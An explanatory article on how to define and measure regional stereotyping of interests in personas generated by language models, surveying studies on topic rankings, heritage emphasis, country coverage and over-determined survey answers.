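# Stereotyped interests by region in personas written by language models: how to measure them and tell them from real differences

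## What does it mean to stereotype a generated persona's interests?

A persona is a short profile of a fictional person, giving a name, an age, a job, a home town and perhaps a hobby or two. The software designer Alan Cooper popularised personas in a 1999 book, as a way for designers to keep a particular kind of customer in mind. *How Is Generative AI Used for Persona Development?* (Amin, Salminen and colleagues, 2025) defines them as "fictitious characters representing archetypal users of a system, product, or service". Until recently, people wrote personas by hand from interviews and surveys, which took time and money. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write them in seconds and by the million.

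A model that writes a persona has to make up details that nobody supplied, often including interests. If it repeatedly gives personas from one country an interest in robotics and personas from another an interest in climate, many readers would call that a stereotype. Amin and colleagues note that people worried about stereotyped personas before language models existed. But "stereotype" can refer to several different complaints, and evidence that would settle one may be useless for another.

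### How a model writes a persona, and what for

In an invented example, a user asks a model, "Write a persona of an adult who lives in Region A. Give a name, age, occupation and main interest." The model might reply, "Mara Lind, 34, plans deliveries for a warehouse. Her main interest is robotics, and she builds small walking machines at weekends."

The user specified the region in the request, but the model chose the topic "robotics". It wrote the topic in the last field, so everything earlier in the text could influence the choice, including the region and the name and job the model had just written. Region can therefore also affect the topic indirectly, through the name or job. For example, a model that gives Region A more engineers will probably also give it more robotics hobbyists.

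Researchers' prompts look much like this one. In *Using AI for User Representation*, Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025) collected 83 persona prompts from 27 research articles, with a median length of 66 words. OpenAI's GPT models accounted for 76% of the model uses, and fewer than a quarter of the articles tried more than one model. The prompts asked for 150 pieces of information, of which 78 were demographic, most often age. They asked for interests five times, hobbies three times, and country, state, city and location once each. Few prompts therefore named both a place and an interest as explicit fields, although some may have included place in the data they inserted.

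Industrial pipelines do combine statistical sampling with text from a language model. In *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, Meyer and Corneil describe how the chip maker Nvidia produced roughly 53 million personas for seven countries. A statistical model built on census tables and other records first draws a consistent set of facts, such as age, education, occupation and place. A language model then receives the name, sex, age, occupation, city, state and county, along with a personality description, and writes several further fields, including a list of hobbies and interests. Its instructions include "avoid stereotypes while acknowledging cultural influences". The census data determine how many electricians in their sixties live in Pittsburgh, but the language model generates their interests, so a collection can have sound demographics and still have the wrong interests.

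Product research is the oldest use for such profiles. In *Synthetic users*, Gu, Chandrasegaran and Lloyd describe personas as storytelling tools that help designers identify a user group's goals and constraints. They also study chatbots that let designers talk with a persona as well as read about it. Marketing departments use buyer personas. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes a collection of 1,031,732 of them, each stored with about five search queries.

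Developers also use personas to make generated training data more varied. A model that receives the same request for a mathematics problem thousands of times tends to produce variations on a few problems. Adding "a chemical kinetics researcher" to the request shifts the problem to reaction rates. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built a collection of just over a billion personas for this purpose, mainly by showing a model web pages and asking who would be likely to read, write or like each one. Meyer and Corneil report that Nvidia likewise uses its personas in its chat data, logic exercises and safety training, among other things.

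A company that wants to test a chatbot can have a second model play the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes the use of such simulated users in standard tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and, more recently, in training them. *MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest project so far. It had GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 play personas in 18,189 trials of surveys, chatbots, websites and apps. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user, and the simulation worked worst as a proxy for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. That result concerns behaviour in conversation,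 not interests.

Finally, some researchers have personas answer surveys, a practice called "silicon sampling". The Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to the news report *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). One reason for caution is that the details a model invents for a persona can shift its answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, started from bare census profiles and had models add measurable facts such as income, then open-ended ones such as leisure preferences, and in the freest version a whole life story. When Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, both wrote the personas and answered for them, the simulated 2024 presidential vote drifted left as the model-written part grew, until every US state went Democratic. This result is about votes,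 but the hobbies the model had invented were part of the profiles it used to choose them.

### Topic shares in two regions

Some notation helps state the complaint about regional interests precisely. The topic share, written p(topic | region), is the fraction of people in a region who are interested in a given topic, where the bar reads "given". Similarly, q(topic | region) is the fraction of a region's personas with that interest.

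In a hypothetical example, regions A and B have 1,000 adults each, and every adult has exactly one main interest. A model writes 1,000 personas for each region. The shares are as follows.

| Main interest | People in A (p) | People in B (p) | Personas for A (q) | Personas for B (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 12% | 8% | 20% | 4% |
| Climate | 10% | 14% | 6% | 24% |
| Everything else | 78% | 78% | 74% | 72% |

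In this notation, p(robotics | A) = 0.12 and q(robotics | A) = 0.20. Region and topic are associated whenever the topic shares differ between regions, because knowing where someone lives then helps predict their interests. They are associated among both the people in the table and the personas. Several statistics can measure the strength of the association.

The joint distribution shows how often attributes occur together. Of the 2,000 people in the example, 120 live in A and have robotics as their main interest, so p(A, robotics) = 0.06. The marginal distribution shows how often each attribute occurs on its own. Robotics is the main interest of 200 of the 2,000 people, or 10%. A set of personas can match that 10% and still be badly wrong about the regions. For example, the total would be the same if robotics were the main interest of 20% of the personas in A and none in B.

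This matters because population data often come one attribute at a time, as Li, Chen and colleagues point out about the US census. The MatrAIx project goes further than most to address this. It draws each attribute of a synthetic profile conditionally on others (education given age, for instance), and Li, Hao and colleagues add a link between two attributes only when a source directly reports one. Even so, they adjusted their released set of about a million personas to published totals for only four attributes: age, region, gender identity, and urban or rural residence. They describe the result as a best-effort match on those four, not as representative coverage of all 1,290 attributes in the scheme. Interests are among the other attributes, so the set can have the right number of people from a region and still give them the wrong interests.

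### What people mean by "stereotype"

In the broadest usage, any association between region and topic is a stereotype. The personas in the table are stereotyped by this definition because 20% differs from 4%, and showing this requires no data on real people.

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to gender and occupation in one of their measures. They had several versions of Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM, now very old models, write personas for people in 40 occupations. For each occupation they took the gap between the male and female shares, ignoring its direction, and then averaged the gaps. The score is zero only if the shares are equal in every occupation. The real population would fail a similar standard for regions, since 12% is not 8%. A model could pass only by giving A and B the same mix of interests, which would erase a real difference. Lum and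 colleagues kept a separate score for whether the personas leaned towards the gender that is actually in the majority in each occupation, but that score doesn't show whether the lean is bigger than the real one.

In a narrower usage, personas are stereotyped only if they show a stronger association between region and interest than real people do. For example, adults in Region A might be more interested in robotics than adults in Region B, while the personas show a much larger difference in the same direction. Identifying this kind of stereotyping requires data on real people, which raises the question of which people are the right comparison.

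Evidence from survey answers is split on whether models exaggerate differences between groups. Chen (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models on questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey and found that identity predicted attitudes far more strongly in the models' answers than it does among real people. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found mostly the reverse, with the median model's differences between groups about a fifth as large as those that real respondents reported. Neither result is about interests. Anyone who audits personas for regional interests should therefore be prepared to find differences that are either exaggerated or understated.

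The remaining usage is about a single person. Someone takes a pattern that holds for a group and uses it to decide what one member of the group is like. This inference can be wrong even when the group shares are accurate. An assistant that knows only that a user lives in Region A, and concludes that the user's main interest is robotics, will be wrong about 88 people in every 100, even though robotics is more popular in A than in B. This usage raises the questions of what anyone may assume about an individual from a group pattern and whether an accurate difference can still be unfair. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how models fabricate user profiles, uses test cases built for this problem. Its prompt for invented users specifies 15 attributes for each user, including city and hobbies, but only three casual statements that the user might make to an assistant. Most of the profile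 stays unmentioned, so anything an assistant adds about the rest is a guess.

A fictional persona can still misrepresent real people when it stands for a whole region. In the prompt collection of Salminen and colleagues, 17 of the 27 entries set the number of personas, and 12 of those 17 asked for one. One persona cannot represent a share of 12%, because Mara Lind either likes robotics or does not. If the model returns robotics whenever the request mentions Region A, the design team's only picture of the region is someone who likes robotics, even though the regional leaning is modest.

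A single profile rarely shows whether a model stereotypes. Li, Chen and colleagues print a sample persona, a 27-year-old data analyst of Chinese ancestry in Manhattan who spends his free time playing basketball, practising Mandarin and trying new restaurants. Plenty of real people fit that description. To learn whether Mandarin turns up too often, one would need many personas with the same background and the share of their real counterparts who practise it. Human judges who read profiles one at a time can easily miss such a pattern. *Deus Ex Machina and Personas from Large Language Models*, the Qatar Computing Research Institute's summary of a 2024 study it ran with partners, reports that evaluators found 450 generated personas believable and not stereotyped, yet the collection had a strong bias towards people from the United States.

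### Who could lose by it

In product research, stereotyped personas can lead a team to design for the wrong people. Lum and colleagues warn that biased personas affect whose needs designers consider. In a simulated marketing task, Chen found that models inflated the gaps between customer segments two- to fourfold, and that a team relying on them would have chosen the wrong segment in half of the US cases. A firm that trusted the personas in the table might decide not to sell robot kits in Region B, because they show 40 enthusiasts per 1,000 adults there instead of the actual 80.

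Training data written from these personas can pass the same bias on to a new model. If personas from region A lead mostly to exercises about robots, and personas from region B to exercises about the climate, the new model learns from text in which the two regions differ more than they really do.

Other people hardly appear. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that personas inferred from web pages tend to miss people with little online presence, such as children and beggars, so they try to fill the gap by asking a model who has a close relationship with the personas they already have. Whole countries can be nearly absent too. In the set that *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) examines, 17.53% of the personas come from the United States, 0.23% from China and 0.07% from Ethiopia. At that rate, 10,000 personas would include about seven Ethiopians, and an interest that one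 in ten Ethiopians has would appear among them less than once on average.

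## What interests do models give to people from different places?

Almost no studies have counted the interests that models give to people from different countries and compared them with real people's interests. The closest is *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (Borah, Jin and Mihalcea, 2025), which compares what people in 18 countries ask about online with what six language models predict those people are curious about. Most other studies of place and personas examine vocabulary, opinions or plots, and cover interests only in passing.

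### Topic rankings for 18 countries

To measure people's interests, Borah and colleagues used 4,455 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a public question-and-answer site that closed in 2021. The questions fall under 16 topics, such as pets, politics, and computers and the internet, and the researchers ranked the topics for each country by number of questions. They then told each model to represent a country's cultural perspective and to rank the same topics by what people there "typically find most interesting in their daily lives".

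They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If d is the number of places between a topic's position in one ranking and its position in the other, and n is the number of topics, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and a shuffled list scores about 0. With 16 topics the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/680, so any score can be converted into a typical distance between a topic's two ranks. The last column below gives this distance as a root mean square. The conversion treats each published score as an average over countries and ignores ties.

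| Model | Correlation with people's ranking | Typical distance per topic |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.17 | 5.9 places |
| *A shuffled list* | *0* | *6.5 places* |
| LLaMA-3-70B | −0.09 | 6.8 places |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 6.9 places |
| Qwen-3-14B | −0.16 | 7.0 places |
| GPT-5 | −0.22 | 7.2 places |
| GPT-4o | −0.29 | 7.4 places |

A random ordering of the topics would, on average, score better than five of the six models. The newest of them, GPT-5, dates from August 2025.

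The models mostly erred in the same direction. They favoured family and entertainment, while the Yahoo users asked more about arts, beauty and business. LLaMA-3-70B put family and relationships first for 16 of the 18 countries. GPT-4o varied its answers more, and its variations look familiar. It put education first for China, India, Singapore, Taiwan and Vietnam (but also for Canada and Germany), politics first for Britain and the United States, arts for France and travel for Australia. A selection of first places:

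| Country (number of questions) | People | LLaMA-3-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina (88) | Family | Family | Family |
| Brazil (351) | Arts | Arts | Family |
| China (74) | Computers | Family | Education |
| France (156) | Education | Arts | Arts |
| Germany (136) | Society and culture | Arts | Education |
| Mexico (54) | Pets | Family | Family |
| United Kingdom (570) | Arts | Arts | Politics |
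| United States (330) | Beauty and style | Arts | Politics |

Borah and colleagues report agreement scores by country for LLaMA-3-8B, the model that agreed most with people. Agreement was highest for Argentina, France and Brazil and negative for Mexico and the United Kingdom, with no pattern by world region. They observe that the model agrees best with people in countries where people fit the stereotype. Their examples are Argentina and Brazil, which they associate with family and entertainment, and France and Germany, which they associate with arts and humanities.

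The published rankings support this for Argentina but not for Brazil, France or Germany. Brazilian users' leading topics were arts, beauty, business and computers. French users' were education, society and culture, and computers, and the German top three did not include arts. One clear case out of four is weak support for the idea, though the idea is sensible, since a model that answers with stereotypes will be right wherever a stereotype is accurate.

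### How far to trust the rankings

In the human data used for comparison, the leading topics appear in alphabetical order for nine of the 18 countries, including India, Britain and the United States. Chance would produce about three such countries at most. Most likely, several topics had equal counts and the software listed the tied ones by name. If so, "arts and humanities" may lead in Britain only because it begins with an A, and any correlation calculated from that order is partly arbitrary.

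In the smaller samples, a few posts could also change the order. Thailand and Vietnam contributed 52 questions each, just over three per topic on average, so two more questions about pets could move that topic up several places. Even with perfect counts, there are only 16 topics to rank, so a single country's correlation has to be above about 0.5 or below about -0.5 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Averaging over 18 countries reduces the uncertainty less than it would if their results were independent, because a model that gives nearly the same ranking everywhere makes similar errors for each country.

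The scores vary widely when a model is retrained. Borah and colleagues made 24 retrained versions of LLaMA-3-8B and tested them on Brazil, Britain and the Philippines. The versions' correlations ranged from −0.50 to 0.43, and only two were higher than the 0.26 that the original model scored with a prompt.

Yahoo's users chose to post questions online, and nobody sampled them to represent their countries. Their questions are also an imperfect guide to what they enjoy. A keen gardener may already know enough not to ask about gardening, and someone who dislikes computers may ask about them often because theirs keeps crashing.

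The word "typically" in the prompt calls for a generalisation about a country, so a model that gives one is following instructions. Its answer is an estimate of the order of the real topic shares, p(topic | region), and may be a poor one. The answer doesn't establish the topic shares among the personas the model would write, q(topic | region). A model that ranks education as Singapore's top interest could still write Singaporean personas who fish, paint and restore motorcycles, or it could give every one of them education as their top interest. The study therefore provides evidence that models generalise poorly about countries, but it doesn't measure how often those generalisations appear in individual personas.

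### Technology, robotics and climate

Two of the 16 topics concern technology, "computers and internet" and "consumer electronics", and none covers climate or robotics. "Computers and internet" was the most common topic in the human questions from China, Taiwan and Vietnam, but it is not among the leading topics that Borah and colleagues list for any of the six models. "Consumer electronics" appears once, in third place in Claude Sonnet 4's list for Taiwan. These results give some reason to doubt that models stereotype East Asians as technology enthusiasts, but the three human samples, with 246 questions in total, are too small to prove the reverse.

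Recommendations to students are another indirect source of evidence. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to suggest universities and master's programmes to invented students from 40 countries. In one version of the prompt, nationality was the only personal detail. With that version, Llama 3.1 8B's most frequent recommendation was computer science for Chinese and Indian students, data science for American, British and Nigerian students, and international relations for Cubans. Mistral 7B's was computer science for all six nationalities. Gemma 7B's was social or public policy for most of them, but business administration for Americans and electrical engineering for Cubans.

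A Cuban student would therefore get a recommendation to study diplomacy, programming or circuits, depending on the model. If the three models shared one stereotype of Cubans, they should have agreed more. Environmental science, the programme closest to climate, was Llama's second most frequent recommendation overall in the nationality-only version, but it did not come first for any of the six groups. For each group, the results show only the most frequent programme, not the size of its lead. Recommending a programme to someone is also not quite the same as attributing an interest to them, and Shailya and colleagues did not compare the recommendations with what students from each country actually choose.

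In *Simulating User Diversity in Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, Ahmad, Hillmann and Möller (2025) had two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, each invent 100 prospective students as varied simulated users for testing a dialogue system. They then tabulated the students' interests in AI, robotics and climate by region. This design is almost exactly what the question calls for, but the sample is far too small to answer it. Some of the counts are 1 or 2, and there are no real students for comparison.

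Such counts are weak evidence of regional differences, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model invents 100 students, 20 from each of five regions, and gives each student a 10% chance of being interested in robotics, regardless of region. Any one region will have no students interested in robotics about 12% of the time and four or more about 13% of the time. Someone comparing all five regions will often find one of each kind, even though the model treated every region alike.

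It is plausible that models give an interest in robotics to personas from one part of the world and an interest in climate to personas from another, but this is largely unmeasured. No study here compares the share of generated personas with either interest to the share of real people from the same region who have it.

### Heritage and home

The evidence is better for interest in one's own culture. It comes partly from a study of racial groups within the United States, so it concerns ethnicity more than country. In *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2025), 126 Americans answered six open questions about themselves, such as what an average day looks like and which skills they excel at. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answered the same questions in the role of people with matching characteristics. The prompts first gave only race, then added age, then gender,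 and finally gave a full profile that included occupation, birthplace and relationship status.

One participant was a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects. She described raising five children, volunteering as a patient advocate and helping young people find jobs. Given only her race, GPT-4o wrote about gospel music, natural hair care and Sunday dinners with cousins. When her age and sex were added, it described a quilter. Given her full profile, including her profession, it still emphasised resilience and often being the only woman and person of colour in the room.

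The researchers checked whether such cases formed a pattern by looking for words that distinguished each group's texts from those of white people. Several of the words below are in effect hobbies or interests.

| Group | Distinctive words in model texts | Distinctive words in people's own texts |
|---|---|---|
| Black | atlanta, music, jazz, justice | skills, analytical, career, tech |
| Asian | heritage, immigrant, kimchi, parents | math, anime, games, language |
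| Hispanic | abuela, salsa, arroz, roots | technical, science, design, god |

In all three groups, words about technology, science or games were more distinctive of real people's self-descriptions than of the models' personas. When a model gave a persona a pastime, it tended to come from a stock image of the group. But "math" and "anime", which would look like stereotyping in generated Asian personas, came from Asian Americans describing themselves. Each group had only 21 to 28 participants, so one anime fan could have a large effect on whether the word counted as distinctive.

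The comparison also favours people, because a prompt that begins by telling a model that it is a Black woman makes race the most prominent fact available. The human participants read only an introduction about how individuals express their identities. Some of the difference may therefore come from the prompt, but probably not all of it, because the racial emphasis persisted when the prompt also supplied a job and other details the model could have written about.

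Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured how much texts about the same group differed in meaning. Human-written texts scored 1.910 for this diversity, and the models' texts scored between 1.621 and 1.713, depending on the prompt. Their novelty score compares the spread within a group with the spread across the whole collection. The models' texts scored 0.314 to 0.453, and human-written texts scored 0.105. The researchers conclude that the models exaggerate the differences between racial groups. This interpretation is reasonable, but the score would also rise if the personas within each group were just more alike.

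Stories written by models show a similar pattern across countries. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate 11,800 stories for 236 countries. The stories included national symbols, but their plots were much the same, with characters reconnecting with tradition. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) reports that Rooein and colleagues, in an earlier collection of children's stories, found that tales about non-Western children tended to stress traditional themes over modern ones. A story's protagonist differs from a persona for product research, but both require the model to give interests to someone from a particular place.

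Models also mention a persona's own part of the world more often when they are given its nationality. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2024), in *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral 7B play people of 193 nationalities. They gave the models 516 adjectives, one at a time, and asked which country came to mind. Compared with the average over all personas, a persona named its own country 16.3% more and its own region 33.5% more. Personas from Eastern Europe named Eastern European countries in about 45% of their answers. The increase for the region was about twice that for the home country, so the effect is not limited to personas naming their own country.

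The questions that models wrote for Borah and colleagues also focused on the persona's own country. LLaMA-3-8B, playing people from Britain, Brazil and other countries, tended to ask about subjects such as French couples' anniversaries and the common reasons for divorce in the UK. The prompt had told it to write from its "cultural context", which encourages such questions. Still, real people from those countries were often curious about other places, and personas interested only in their own country don't reflect that. One user in Britain asked how the world would differ had Britain won the War of 1812, and one in Brazil asked whom others would cheer for in a war between the United States and Russia.

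### Which countries come to mind

Many prompts don't specify a country, so the model's choice of country determines whose interests appear. Kamruzzaman and Kim included a persona described only as "a person", and the 20 countries named most often for it were all Western or Asian. Adding a nationality brought in countries from Africa and Latin America, but about half of all answers still named countries in the United Nations group that covers Western Europe and countries such as the United States. The United States alone accounted for 16%.

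The task in that study was to name a country that fits an adjective. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, the source of the very low figures for China and Ethiopia cited earlier, provides evidence from generated profiles. It uses ten cultural variables, such as religiosity, trust and national pride, whose values can be combined in 93,312 ways. For each combination, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B wrote a persona and chose a plausible country. The United States received the most personas, followed by Poland, which has roughly half a percent of the world's people but received 8.65% of the personas, and Mexico, which received 6.13%.

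These shares show which country the model assigns most often to a given set of values. They are not the model's estimate of the world's population, because every combination of values occurs exactly once, so one that is rare in real life counts as much as a common one. A topic share works in the other direction, starting from the place. Poland could be the country the model assigns most often to a certain outlook even if few of its Polish personas held that outlook.

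In the same set, more than a fifth of the personas work in education and academia, 13.28% in social services and non-profit organisations, and 8.63% in technology. Most are between 30 and 49. Because a model writes hobbies to suit a persona's job and age, the interests in a set like this would probably be skewed even if country had no influence on them.

### Personas judged by people from the country

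Readers may believe a flawed profile of someone from another country because they don't know enough to spot what is wrong with it. Local judges are more likely to notice. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) reports a study in Bangladesh, where the main language is scarce in models' training data. Seven models played Bangladeshis of different religions, genders and party loyalties and answered questions that a sociologist had written about the country. People from the same groups also answered the questions, and three Bangladeshi annotators marked each answer as good or bad.

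They marked about 87% of the people's answers as good, compared with 61.7% for GPT-5, the best model, and 37.3% for AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, the worst. People also scored higher on credibility, with 6.21 on a seven-point scale against 5.48 for GPT-5. The models' answers used more cheerful language, with "harmony" and "freedom" appearing more often and "corruption" and "violence" less often.

The percentages that Prama and colleagues call accuracy rates are hard to interpret because the paper defines a good answer in two ways. In the main text it is one that explains the matter fully, and in the appendix it is one the annotators fully agree with. A complete answer could still be unrepresentative of the group, and annotators could disagree with an answer that is typical of it. The questions were about politics, religion and gender, not hobbies or interests.

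The gaps also varied between groups within Bangladesh. Jamba's answers earned a good mark only 25% of the time when it answered as a supporter of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party and 26.7% when it answered as a Buddhist, while no human group fell below 75%. A model could do tolerably well on Bangladeshis as a whole and still be badly wrong about groups that its portrayal of the country leaves out.

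## Why do models tie interests to nationality?

The evidence on why models tie personas' interests to regions is indirect and comes from studies of other things, such as food, survey answers and short stories. The earliest possible cause in a model's development is its training text.

### What people write about a country

A language model learns which words tend to occur together in a huge collection of text. How often text mentions something is a poor guide to how common it is, because people seldom write down what everyone already knows. Researchers call this reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) points out that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may well be more common. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text mentions an object's colour less often when the object has one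 typical colour than when it comes in several.

Writing about countries probably works the same way and dwells on what sets a place apart. Economists have a formula for a similar habit in human judgement. As *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains, Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer measure how representative a trait is of a group by comparing its frequency there with its frequency in another group:

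representativeness = p(trait | group) / p(trait | other group).

In the earlier example, robotics scores 1.5 for Region A (12% against 8%), climate scores 0.71, and everything else together scores 1. Robotics is the most representative interest of Region A even though most people there prefer something else. If writers describe Region A by what is representative of it, their text will make an interest in robotics seem more common there than it is. Under this theory, a stereotype can exaggerate a real difference. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies the theory to models' political stereotypes.

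Outsiders write much of the text about some countries, which probably makes this worse. Text on poorly represented groups is more often about them than from them, according to *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025). *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that in a late 2025 release of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplies much training data, 42.08% of the content was in English and only 6.48% in Russian, the next most common language. In a filtered version of the archive, an estimated 51.3% of the content was hosted in the United States and 3.4% in India, which came second. Hosting is only a rough guide to authorship because websites often use servers abroad, as *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) warns. But *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) also describes an audit of text, speech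 and video datasets that put the average share of South American data below 0.2%.

The closest evidence that such text shapes what models write about people from a country comes from a study of food and clothing. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is open to search. They had it complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. They then searched the training text for documents that linked each food or garment to the culture. They classed an item as memorised for a culture if that culture accounted for an unusually large share of the documents mentioning the item.

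The more documents mentioned a culture, the more foods the model had memorised for it (a correlation of 0.67). Miso soup was one such food for Japan. Most answers, however, were generic. Items that the model gave to at least half of the cultures, such as chicken, rice and jeans, made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers, while memorised items averaged only 4% and 1%. Mexico was an extreme case, with memorised foods in 42% of its answers, while Trinidad had none. The model also gave some cultures items from better-documented ones, such as kimonos for Koreans.

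If interests follow the same pattern as food, models should give stereotyped hobbies mainly to people from countries that are discussed often, and generic or borrowed hobbies to everyone else. That would fit the rankings Borah and colleagues got from LLaMA-3-70B, in which family came first almost everywhere. This is a guess, because nobody has traced hobbies in this way and OLMo-7B is an old, small model.

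Two other results suggest that models do more than repeat what they have read. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models amplify reporting bias, but very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, overcame some of it. This may not carry over to interests, because people agree on the typical colour of an object but not on the typical hobby of a country. Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, collected stereotypes that Reddit users said were true of themselves. Nationality or place of origin was the largest category, with 241 mentions. Six open models filled in the missing half of such statements correctly at most 10% of the time. The test is strict, since a model could have learned a different stereotype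 of Germans from the one a particular Reddit user mentioned, and the researchers consider tests of this kind inadequate.

### The typical answer for a profile

Even a model that had learned the true topic shares could produce stereotyped personas if it always chose each region's most common interest. Suppose that the 78% of people with other interests are spread over dozens of hobbies, none above 5%. A model that drew people at random would give robotics to about 12 of every 100 personas from Region A. A model that always chose the most common interest would give robotics to all 100, and climate to all 100 personas from Region B, even though the regions differ by only four percentage points on each topic.

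Survey answers from models look more like the second case. The most detailed evidence, which concerns attitudes, comes from *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026). The study used profiles of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each profile had 31 attributes: the person's country, nine facts such as age and household income, and 21 statements about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, both models from 2025, received each profile with one question at a time and answered as that person. The 15 questions covered subjects including trust, immigration, religion and climate.

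Suchecki and Florès then used the same 31 attributes to predict the real answers and the models' answers. People who share a profile still disagree about many things, so the attributes predict their answers only weakly. If a model behaved like a respondent drawn at random from the people who fit a profile, its answers should be about as hard to predict. To put people and models on one scale, the researchers multiplied the share of variance that the attributes explained (R²) by the spread of the answers relative to people's:

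explained variance = R² × variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers.

The averages over the 15 questions were as follows.

| In units of the variance of people's answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The profile accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Measurement error in the survey makes people look somewhat less predictable than they are, but it could explain the whole gap only if it accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

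They also estimated the expected answer for each profile. After they removed each model's average error on each question, its answers were closer to that expected answer than the real respondents' answers were. But the models' answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people they were meant to represent.

Repeating the questions added little variation. GPT-5-mini answered each question three times for 1,000 of the profiles, and the variation between its attempts was only 12% of the variation among people that the profile leaves unexplained. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o the same question 50 times for the same persona, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time. When they asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution of public answers directly, its error was less than half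 as large as when they pooled answers from separate personas. A model can therefore estimate fairly well how opinions vary and still fail to reproduce that variation when it plays one person at a time.

### Country is not always the strongest cue

A model's answers can depend too heavily on a persona's profile without depending too heavily on its nationality. Among real people, country accounted for 32.3% of the variation in answers that Suchecki and Florès could predict, compared with only 13.8% for Gemini and 8.9% for GPT-5-mini, which relied more on personal values. In absolute terms, country explained somewhat more variation in Gemini's answers than in people's (0.087 against 0.060) and less in GPT-5-mini's (0.037).

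The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to be the strongest predictor of a model's answers. On personal responsibility for climate change, for example, "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers. For people it accounted for 25%, and country was a better predictor. When the researchers hid the strongest predictor from GPT-5-mini, the second-ranked attribute replaced it for 13 of the 15 questions. Another attribute could likewise replace region if region were hidden, so hiding it may not prevent stereotyped interests.

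Most persona prompts don't list a person's values. If a prompt gives only a country, an age and a job, the model has fewer cues to the person's tastes, so country may matter more. In the survey study, country was GPT-5-mini's strongest cue for trust in other people and for whether the political system gives people a say, two questions with no obvious match among the values. But when the study hid the model's three strongest cues for each question, country did not generally take their place. Its contribution fell from 0.037 to about 0.01, partly because country was itself one of the hidden cues for five questions. The model also still had 28 attributes to work with, far more than a typical persona prompt provides.

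One of the 15 questions is about an interest, and its result goes against the general pattern. When asked how interested they were in politics, 33% of real respondents said "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. Because so many personas gave the same answer, the profile explained less variation for the models (0.100 for Gemini and 0.054 for GPT-5-mini) than for people (0.208). Rating one's interest in politics differs from choosing a hobby out of hundreds, so models may not assign hobbies the same way. But the result shows that a preference for typical answers can make personas from different countries more alike.

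### One or two attributes at a time

A person's interests depend on many characteristics besides nationality, and models may combine these characteristics badly when they write a profile. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested this with 15 waves of a US opinion survey, so this evidence also concerns attitudes. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to estimate how 1,000 people with one, two or three given characteristics would answer each question. They then compared the estimates with the answers of real people who had those characteristics.

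The test compared patterns in the models' errors. A model makes one pattern of errors when estimating the views of Black respondents and another for Republicans. Its errors for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of the two patterns if it uses both race and party, or just one of the patterns if it uses only one of those facts. A single pattern was the better match in 75–82% of cases, depending on the model.

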